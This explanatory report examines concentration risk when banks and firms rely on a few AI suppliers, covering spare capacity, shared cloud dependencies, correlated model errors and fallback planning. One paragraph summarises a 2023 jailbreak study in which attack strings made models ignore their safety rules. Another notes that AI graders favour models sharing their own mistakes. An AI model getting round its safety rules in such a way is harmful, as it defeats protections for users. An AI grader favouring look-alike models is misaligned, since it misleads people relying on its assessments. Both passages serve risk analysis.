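Suppose a supplier handling 40% of all AI work fails, and its rivals are running at 85% of their capacity. They are doing 60 units of work out of every 100, so their full capacity is 60 / 0.85, or 70.6 units. They have room for 10.6 more units, about a quarter of the 40 that need a new home. In general, if the failed supplier's share is s and its rivals use a fraction u of their capacity, they can take

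(1 − s)(1/u − 1) / s

of the lost work.

| What fails, with rivals at 85% of capacity | Work lost | Rivals' spare room | Share they can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier with 40% | 40 | 10.6 | 26% |
| One of five equal suppliers | 20 | 14.1 | 71% |
| Two of five equal suppliers that share a cloud | 40 | 10.6 | 26% |
| One of ten equal suppliers | 10 | 15.9 | All of it |

Concentration therefore increases the risk in two ways, because losing a large supplier leaves more work to move and fewer rivals to take it. But even in a market of five equal suppliers, three tenths of the lost supplier's work would go undone.

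To absorb the whole loss in the first row, rivals would have to run at 60% of capacity or less in normal times, which would take about 42% more processors for the same work. A seller that paid for the extra processors would have higher costs than its competitors every day, but would gain extra sales only on the rare day when a competitor failed. Strong price competition discourages this spare capacity, which is one way a competitive market can still be fragile.

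The example treats all work as equally urgent and demanding, but customers could postpone some of it or use a lower effort setting. If everyone who lost access moved to a model that needs a quarter of the computing per task, the same spare processors would cover all 40 units. The available capacity also depends on the cause of the failure. When a developer withdraws a model for legal or commercial reasons, a cloud can load another model onto the processors that ran it, which it can't do after a fire in a data centre.

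But 85% is an average, and there would be much less spare capacity during a failure at the busiest hour. Suppliers would probably also serve their existing customers first. Windsurf faced such a shortage when it lost its Claude supply in 2025.

Supervisors would need each supplier's capacity and its use by hour to do this sum with real numbers. Developers don't generally publish either.

### Shared clouds and chips

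The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. It considers chips the most concentrated. A bank that uses models from two developers may still depend on a single chip supplier and a single cloud provider.

Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 50 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each model's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share. Each model is as reliable as before, but both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. A bank that looked at the two suppliers separately would see no difference between these cases.

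Shared suppliers can be hard to spot. On the day the EU published its DORA list, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare was not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) cites the outage as a sign of how much depends on suppliers further down the chain, and argues that some unlisted companies might meet the four criteria for inclusion.

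A common cause can also be legal. One change in US export rules could cut a European bank off from two American developers, even if they use separate clouds. The FSB's indicators would capture this risk because they include exposure to AI services from particular countries.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Users notice when a model goes down, but they may not notice when several models misread the same kind of document, because each firm's software keeps running and gives the same wrong answer. Banks that had chosen different suppliers could then refuse the same sound borrowers or approve the same fraud.

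Counting how often two models are right or wrong together exaggerates how alike they are, because two accurate models are usually both right. A better measure is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, which researchers call error consistency. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and unrelated errors, the expected agreement is

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

With an observed agreement of c, the error consistency is

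k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if the models always succeed and fail together.

Suppose the furniture retailer's model and a rival each resolve 80% of queries. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 4% of queries, and e would be 68%. In a test, both fail on 12% and both succeed on 72%, so c is 84% and k is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. The rival then resolves only 8 of every 20 queries that the first model fails on, compared with 16 if their failures were unrelated.

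Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of just its top choice. If the retailer's two models took a four-option test with the same success rates, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed, their score would be 0.4 instead of 0.5.

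The researchers applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which also held within individual subjects.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another.

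| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer observed | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the possible maximum | 40% | 34% |

Among the 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 models, the company effect was about 7 points and the accuracy effect about 5. Buying from two developers therefore protects less than it seems to if both models are among the best.

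One unusual pair, an older Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A bank that used one to check the other would have had almost no check. A supervisor could use the same comparison to find models that may share an origin.

They also tested how overlap affects job applicants. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and in a simulation each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants may not have suited any of the jobs.

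A second simulation, in which each firm could hire one person, complicates the case for variety. Among the ways of using AI it compared, having each firm use a recent, accurate model led firms to hire the best-fitting applicants most often, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models. Using a worse model just to be different made the average firm worse off.

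### Do mistakes on tests predict mistakes at work?

Both studies use multiple-choice questions, which give models only a few wrong answers to choose from. In practice, models write free text, use tools and look things up. *Artificial Hivemind*, published later in 2025 by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, put 100 open-ended requests to a range of language models and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers. This suggests that the resemblance extends beyond tests, but models that write similar metaphors are not making the same error, and a bank would still have to look for shared errors in its own work.

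Mistakes in the answer keys could also create part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of questions on a four-option test, and two models' own errors are unrelated. If both models score about 58%, they would give the same "wrong" answer on about 37% of the questions they both miss, close to the 33% expected by chance. If both score about 90%, they would do so on about 87%, because for most of those questions both models would be right and the key wrong. A 2024 review of MMLU, the source of many of the questions, estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions had some kind of error, though not all of these were wrong keys. Wrong keys probably can't explain the whole result, since Goel and colleagues found the same trend on a second, unrelated set of tests.

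The models are also old, with the most recent ones in the hiring simulation dating from late 2024. Neither study shows why errors converge. Today's leading models still have different strengths, but their errors could overlap anyway, because two models can rank differently on physics and coding and fail many of the same physics questions.

Whether two banks make the same mistakes also depends on the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model. Banks that use the same model may make different mistakes if their instructions and tools differ, and a software fault in a shared harness may affect banks that use different models.

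Whether models are vulnerable to the same attacks has to be tested separately. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text that made open-weight models ignore their safety rules, then tried them on closed models. The strings worked in up to 84% of attempts on OpenAI's then-current models and in 2% on Anthropic's Claude. A firm with access to both could have switched to Claude during such an attack, but an error score from ordinary questions could not have shown that.

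### Choosing a second model

The easiest model to switch to is one that does the same work equally well, but such a model often makes similar mistakes. The retailer can see the effect of these shared mistakes by comparing two candidates for its second supplier. Its current model handles about 33,000 conversations a day and resolves 80% of queries.

| | Close match | Different model |
|---|---|---|
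| Queries resolved | 80% | 77% |
| Queries that both it and the current model fail on | 12% | 6% |
| Extra staff cost for each day it replaces the current model | None | $4,000 |
| Staff cost saved each day if it retries the current model's failures | $10,700 | $18,700 |

If the retailer uses the second model only as a fallback, the close match is better. If the second model also takes over queries that the first fails on, the different model saves $8,000 a day more, enough to offset its disadvantage over two days as a fallback. But the retailer gets this saving only if its software can tell when the first model has failed. If the software can't, the retailer could still send cases where the two models disagree to a person, which also works best when the models' errors differ.

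Supervisors face the same choice for a whole sector. They could push banks towards different models, but each bank would give up some accuracy for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Requiring variety makes most sense where a shared mistake could move a market or shut many people out of a service. For answering customers' questions, a tested fallback is probably enough.

### Measuring resilience

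The first number to collect is the time to recover, measured from the loss of a model until its replacement reaches an acceptable standard. For the retailer, that is ten weeks. If the retailer tested a second model in advance, recovery might take two hours.

The value of that preparation depends on how often access fails. A day without any model would cost the retailer about $107,000, if it could find enough staff to take the extra queries. With the different model ready in two hours, the day would cost about $12,600. Preparing it might cost $32,000, as in the retailer's swap test, and sending it 5% of conversations to keep it tested would cost about $6,000 a month in extra staff time. The plan would pay for itself in the first year if the retailer expects just over one full day of outage. A bank could do a similar calculation, but it would leave out the losses of everyone waiting for a payment,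 which are the main reason for a supervisor to set a maximum recovery time.

The second number is error overlap, which a firm should measure on its own past cases, weighting each mistake by the harm it would do. People should check a sample of the results, because Goel and colleagues found that AI graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Alibaba grader gave a small Alibaba model 71% and a larger Meta model 67%, although the Meta model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. A retailer that let its current model grade the candidates would be steered towards one that makes similar mistakes.

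Rivals' capacity to take on lost work is harder to measure, because no single customer can see it. Suppose a supplier handles 40 of every 100 units of work, its two rivals handle 30 each and run at 85% of capacity, and all its customers have named the same rival as their fallback. Each customer could pass a drill by moving its work there for an afternoon. In a real failure, they would all move at once, and that rival would have room for only 5.3 of the 40 units, or 13%.

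To find this out, a supervisor has to combine the plans. Financial firms in the EU already name alternative suppliers in their DORA registers where they have identified any, so supervisors could add up the work that would go to each supplier and ask how much it could take on. They could then run a joint drill in which many banks switch in the same hour, with the usual cloud also unavailable. In the UK, banks still have to test their own response to disruption even when a provider has been designated as a critical third party (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).
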